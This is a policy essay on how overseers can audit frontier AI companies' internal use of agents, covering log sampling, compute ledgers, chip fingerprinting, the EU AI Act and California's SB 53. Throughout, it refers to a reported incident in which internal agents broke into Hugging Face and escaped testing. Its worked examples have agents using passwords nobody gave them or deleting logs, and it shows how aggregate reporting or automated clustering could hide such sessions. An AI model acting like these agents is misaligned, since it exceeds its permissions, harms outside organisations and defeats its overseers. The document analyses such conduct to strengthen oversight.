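Chance hardly affects the results of large samples. If agents chose the experiment in 5% of 250,000 sampled sessions, the margin of error would be about a tenth of a percentage point, so the overseer would easily detect a rise to 8% the next month. Anthropic (2026) already samples customer conversations every day, which lets it study hourly patterns, and similar sampling of internal sessions would show if agents were taking over work at weekends. Counts from logs also avoid the guesswork that METR (2026) criticised in Anthropic's staff survey.

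The answers would still depend on an AI model's reading of each transcript. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small, and advises researchers always to allow the answer "nothing notable". The instructions for writing clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so agreeing with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Software logs can check some of the model's labels, though they don't record whether an agent was trying to deceive someone. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic found code changes in the logs of more than 90% of the sessions its model had labelled as creating or changing code.

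Usage records may not show whether a person or an agent started a session. In a February analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) noted that when one agent starts another, the messages it sends can look the same in the record as messages a person typed. A spot check of 100 messages from its most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. In a company where agents routinely manage other agents, the software would need to label each message as coming from a person or an agent when it is sent.

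The terms would also have to change for audits of internal agents' logs. In the pilot, Anthropic was allowed to remove its confidential information from the results. The researchers lost little by this because the conversations belonged to customers. Almost everything in an internal agent's log is confidential, so the same right would let a company withhold nearly all of it. The main material removed from the pilot's results was descriptions of how people got past safeguards. For agents, the same cut would remove what an overseer most needs to know.

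### Five serious cases among 250,000

Suppose a company's agents run 250,000 sessions in a month, and in five of them an agent uses a password nobody gave it. If the company publishes a table of sessions by category but hides any category with fewer than 100 sessions, a category containing only those five would not appear.

| What the agent mainly did | Sessions | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
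| Wrote or fixed code | 141,000 | 141,000 |
| Ran experiments | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| Analysed results | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| Wrote documents | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| Used a password it had no right to | 5 | nothing |

An overseer who knows the total can subtract the visible rows and find that five sessions are missing. If the list of categories is fixed and only one is blank, the overseer also knows what happened in those sessions. The appendix describes this kind of recovery and doesn't treat it as a privacy violation unless it exposes a person or an organisation. But the company can easily prevent it. If the company reports percentages to one decimal place, the four visible rows add up to exactly 100%. If it lets software form the clusters, as Insights does for open-ended questions, the software may merge the five sessions into "ran experiments", leaving no gap.

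Insights might have no category for the behavior an auditor is looking for, because it puts each conversation in only one cluster. If an agent spent nine hours tidying up training code and one minute deleting a log, Claude would probably file the session under tidying code. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared the work, and a tool that reads sessions one at a time can miss a plan spread over all of them.

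Small samples make rare cases even harder to find. If the company had run 5 million sessions, five of them serious, a random sample of 250,000 would have only a 23% chance of including at least one serious session.

Lowering the threshold to one session would help, and it would raise fewer privacy concerns for internal agents than for consumers. Anthropic requires each result to cover a meaningful range of users to protect them, but agents have no privacy to protect. Employees and business secrets still need some protection, which an overseer bound to secrecy could provide. Requiring a minimum number of accounts would be particularly bad here, because a team of 12 researchers might run 40,000 sessions on the next model, and the rule could hide all of them for coming from too few accounts.

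To find serious misbehaviour, an overseer would do better to have software flag suspicious sessions and people read them. Suppose a detector catches four of the five bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the ordinary ones. It produces 1,254 alerts, of which 1,250 are false. At ten minutes each, one person would need a little over five weeks to read them, which is tedious but feasible. Publishing the 0.5% flag rate without this review would overstate the problem about 250 times.

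### Counting chips

Compute accounting means keeping a ledger of what a company's chips do. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for an hour. A company with 200,000 chips has 144 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its ledger might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Use | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 58 | 40% |
| Training the next model | 36 | 25% |
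| Research experiments | 29 | 20% |
| Staff and agents using models internally | 14 | 10% |
| Idle or under repair | 7 | 5% |

An overseer would learn from the second row that a large model is on its way, since 36 million chip-hours is 50,000 chips running all month. If the fourth row had been 3% in January, the overseer would know that internal use had grown much faster than the rest of the business and could ask why. Nobody could rebuild a model from this table, but a rival could learn how much the company spends on training and on serving customers. A company might therefore reasonably give the full ledger to the overseer and publish only the shares, or nothing.

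METR's review of Anthropic, which drew on records of training compute, is the closest real example. According to the Indian Express, METR said the model codenames it received weren't the ones Anthropic uses internally. Using different names protects secrecy, but an overseer matching a ledger against job records or staff conversations would need the real names or a table translating them.

An overseer can also compare the ledger with the usage logs. If one chip produces about 500 tokens a second, the 14 million chip-hours of internal use should produce about 25 trillion tokens. Logs that account for only 10 trillion would suggest missing sessions. A smaller gap might have a harmless cause, because chips are often idle between requests and some models run more slowly than others.

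The ledger is no help in detecting small incidents. At the same speed, a hundred rogue sessions of a million tokens each would use about 55 chip-hours out of 144 million.

### How a company could mislabel the work

A company that wanted to hide internal use could run its own agents on the servers it uses for customers and record all the computing as customer use. It could also split a secret training run into pieces and label them research experiments, or rent chips under another firm's name and leave them out of its records.

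Even an honest company may be unsure how to label some of its computing. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing is the model writing answers to be scored, which looks like ordinary use. Agents that write practice problems for the next model arguably count as both training and internal use. The overseer and the company would have to settle such cases before the first report, or the company could move work between rows whenever a total looked awkward.

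Outside records make some of these tricks harder. The overseer can compare the customer row with the tokens customers paid for, after allowing for free users. Chip invoices, cloud contracts and electricity readings help the overseer estimate the number of chips. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 200,000 chips need 280 megawatts, and a steady reading of 350 megawatts would suggest about 50,000 more. The pattern of chip activity also helps distinguish training from customer use. Chips that train one large model together exchange data constantly and tend to speed up and pause in step, while customer demand follows the time of day. A company could disguise the pattern with dummy work, but that would waste chip time.

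Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it held in memory, and the developer would keep a detailed transcript of every training run. An inspector would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer for the transcripts that explain them, and re-run parts of those transcripts. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stockpile. Checking a few hundred chips would probably expose a secret training run unless it was very small.

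Shavit wanted to use weight fingerprints to enforce rules on large training runs, but they might also reveal something about internal use. Weights change constantly during training and stay fixed during use, so a fingerprint that stayed the same for days would suggest the model was in use. Comparing the fingerprint with a list of commitments to known checkpoints would show which model it was, but not whether the requests came from a customer or from an agent working on the model's successor.

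In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues look for several independent ways to verify compliance with such agreements, because any one method might fail. Some methods use security features inside chips or monitoring devices attached to them, but much of that technology still needs to be built or seriously tested. Others rely on people, including whistleblowers. These could start sooner and are well suited to detecting mislabelled computing jobs, because the engineers who schedule a company's jobs usually know what they are for.

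## What a regulator can demand: the EU AI Act and newer laws

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and OpenAI set the terms on which Apollo and Transluce will see its models. A regulator with legal powers doesn't need the company's consent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the most detailed such powers, under the AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which include Claude and GPT. On paper, the Commission can now demand almost everything that METR and others have had to negotiate for. It is much less clear whether it can do so for a model that a company uses only internally.

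### Questions first, then the model

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The provider must answer the request, which has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

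The main difference from METR's questionnaires is the threat of a fine. When OpenAI said it had shut down the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack and then found another checkpoint, it faced no legal penalty for the mistake. An incomplete answer to the Commission could lead to a fine if the company had been negligent. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

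If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult a board of EU member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses access risks the same fine.

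Neither article provides for interviewing staff or searching offices, both of which the Commission can do in competition cases. The regulator therefore has a stronger claim to the model and to written answers than to what employees know but never wrote down. The whistleblower tool that Andreas Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* might fill some of this gap.

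### What "further technical means" can include

The wording of Article 92 leaves it unclear whether the Commission can ask for weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July, settles the question. Access may include:

- an API;
- "internal access";
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
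- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators similar access in September, but OpenAI's assessors didn't get it.

Two of the smaller rules deal with problems that evaluators have had. The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes, so a company can't comply by offering an account too slow to use. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach got through their transcripts only because OpenAI raised their limit tenfold. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This legal protection is a weaker way to keep an auditor's questions secret than an enclave, because the Commission has to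 trust the company to have turned off every log. Turning off the logs also weakens security, since they would help reveal a thief using a stolen Commission password.

An evaluator can have access to a model's weights without receiving a copy, for example by getting activations or gradients from the company's own servers or from an enclave. The regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and Article 78 of the Act limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary. A company facing a demand for a copy could therefore make a good argument that the Commission should accept the use of the weights instead, but it would have a much weaker argument for refusing both.

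The rules on experts may cause more trouble. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce have all signed agreements with OpenAI, and METR has worked with four large developers. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic bar would exclude the people with the most practice in testing frontier models, because they got it by working with the companies. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who loses independence or handles secrets carelessly.

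### How the Commission has to treat trade secrets

A trade secret isn't a ground for refusing a request under Article 91 or 92, but the people who receive the information have a duty to protect it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces the text enacted in 2024, which requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities must also have effective cybersecurity and delete data once they no longer need it. The July regulation extends these duties to the outside experts and requires the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

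*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which more sensitive information goes to a smaller audience under confidentiality. Regulators get technical documentation, companies that build on the model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

The July regulation also protects one company's secrets when they are part of the evidence against another. Suppose the Commission is considering fining OpenAI, and its file includes documents from Anthropic. OpenAI has a right to see the evidence, but the Commission shows the full file only to named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside OpenAI, who can't pass the contents on. If one of them takes a job with OpenAI or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, the Commission has to be told and given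 an assurance that the person no longer has access. These restrictions are similar to the "attorneys' eyes only" rule in the New York Times case. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers.

In these proceedings the Commission can overrule a company's redactions. It can require the company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and to supply a short public description of everything it has redacted. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. METR had no such power over Anthropic's redactions in November.

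But the public might learn less from a Commission evaluation than from METR. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings, and Article 78 gives officials a reason to be cautious about doing so. The Commission would also become an attractive target for hackers, a risk that Hurel and colleagues didn't rate.

### "Appropriate" access in the Code of Practice

Articles 91 and 92 cover what the Commission can demand for itself, while the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in 2025, covers the evaluators that companies hire. Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider can show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

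Signatories to the Code promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it, and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice. Access can count as appropriate if it is "best practice", "the state of the art", or more innovative than either. A company could claim to comply whether it offered an ordinary API account or access to the model's activations.

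Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, and suggest that each corresponds to one of these standards.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box | minimal | best practice | a minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial | the state of the art | a release with a significant jump in capability |
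| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive | more innovative | a step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

These levels describe what an evaluator receives, unlike the similarly named AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues. An AL3 evaluation of one model could therefore still support only limited assurance about the company.

The proposal would make it easier to describe what access an evaluator had. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would apparently rank as AL1 on model access, although METR received far more than a customer does. The three levels are probably too coarse for a case like this.

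The bigger difficulty is who chooses the level. AL3 is for step changes in capability, but before the evaluation only the company knows how large the change is. If it calls its model a minor update, it only has to give the evaluator AL1 access, and an AL1 evaluation might not show that the label was wrong. The mapping is also the researchers' own reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change.

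The Commission has started to give its own interpretation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission's requests to companies came with guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission began with formal requests under Article 91. Mätzler dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his firm represents model providers and watched the process directly. According to Virkkunen, about 10 companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety, and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic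 and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after they reach the market.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, when the AI Office sends a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished product, the recipient doesn't have to answer, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 makes no such exception for providers of general-purpose models, so they shouldn't have taken the title to mean that answering was optional.

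The agents' attacks on other companies became the first real test. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen discussed the incidents with the scientific panel on 9 October, then confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office was investigating the two companies. The requests it describes cover the same topics as the August letters, so they may be the same requests.

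These reports describe written questions, and none mentions a formal order for access under Article 92. The Commission has tested at least one frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos, but The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that US export control orders delayed the testing by months. An EU official admitted this could happen again. A fine of 3% of turnover may not persuade a company to break the law of its home country. The AI Office also has only about 125 staff, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says that is nowhere near enough.

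### Does the Act reach a model used only inside a company?

The Act's duties apply when a model is sold or supplied. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, after this summer's amendments, the Act still applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point.

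A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the AI Act's rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control with such effects. Benifei and three other lawmakers disagree, and say that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. Lawyers have also disputed how far the Commission's powers extend, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

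The answer probably depends on the model.

**A released model that staff also use.** OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, so the Commission can evaluate it under Article 92. The model powered a few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's safety duties for the released model plausibly cover risks that arise when its own staff run it.

The Act will eventually cover a checkpoint that the company plans to release. Until then, possibly for months, the exclusion for development seems to apply.

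The Commission's reading looks weakest for a model that the company never releases, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others in the course of business, and a company doesn't supply a model to someone when the model breaks into their servers.

The Commission has one helpful passage, recital 97, in the explanatory text before the Act's articles. It says that the obligations for models shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could also argue that a model that writes the code for the next commercial release is essential for providing a product. Still, a court might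 well side with the companies, because a recital can help interpret the articles but can't override them.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its power would begin only after a model had escaped and done damage in Europe. It would have no right to examine an unreleased model that was running a company's experiments. The July regulation lets the Commission act urgently to keep a dangerous model off the market, but this sanction would do little to deter a company that never meant to sell the model.

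A less direct route, through Article 55 of the Act, doesn't depend on the escape theory. Article 55 requires providers to protect their most capable released models, and the infrastructure they run on, against cyberattack. If unreleased agents can reach the servers that hold a released model's weights, the agents' permissions affect whether the provider is meeting this duty, and Article 91 covers any information necessary to judge that. The July break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems makes it reasonable to ask about these permissions. The Commission could learn which internal agents have access to what, and whether any have broken in, but it would be harder to justify asking how much of the company's research the agents do.

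### American laws and the White House Accord

Unlike the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. But the state gets only this summary, because SB 53 gives officials no right to test the model or read the logs behind the assessment.

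A developer can redact the safety documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The summaries and incident reports it sends to the state are exempt from public records requests. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the attack on Hugging Face didn't count as one. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation at the time of the attack.

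The table compares what each arrangement gives an overseer.

| Arrangement | What the overseer gets | Protection for secrets | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 91 | documents and written answers | officials' duty of confidentiality | disputed, with a possible route through cybersecurity |
| EU, Article 92 | the model, with up to employee-level access or more | the same duty, which also binds outside experts | disputed |
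| EU Code of Practice | "appropriate" access for evaluators the company hires | contracts with the evaluators | no clearer than the Act |
| California, SB 53 | the company's summaries and incident reports | redactions, and exemption from records requests | covered |
| White House Accord | whatever the company shows its auditor | contracts with the auditor | up to the company |

The Accord is voluntary, so a regulator can't use the Accord's pledge on outside auditors to get a model or a document. A company could satisfy the pledge with an auditor who reads only the company's own reports about itself.

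An audit required by law can have the same defect. California and Illinois passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and the proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would add a federal law. The most important provision in any such law sets what the auditor may see and who can refuse access. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that this provision shouldn't set one level of access for every audit, because the access an auditor needs depends on the question. A law could instead state what the auditor has to find out and give the auditor a right to whatever access that requires, which is roughly how the EU's July regulation works.
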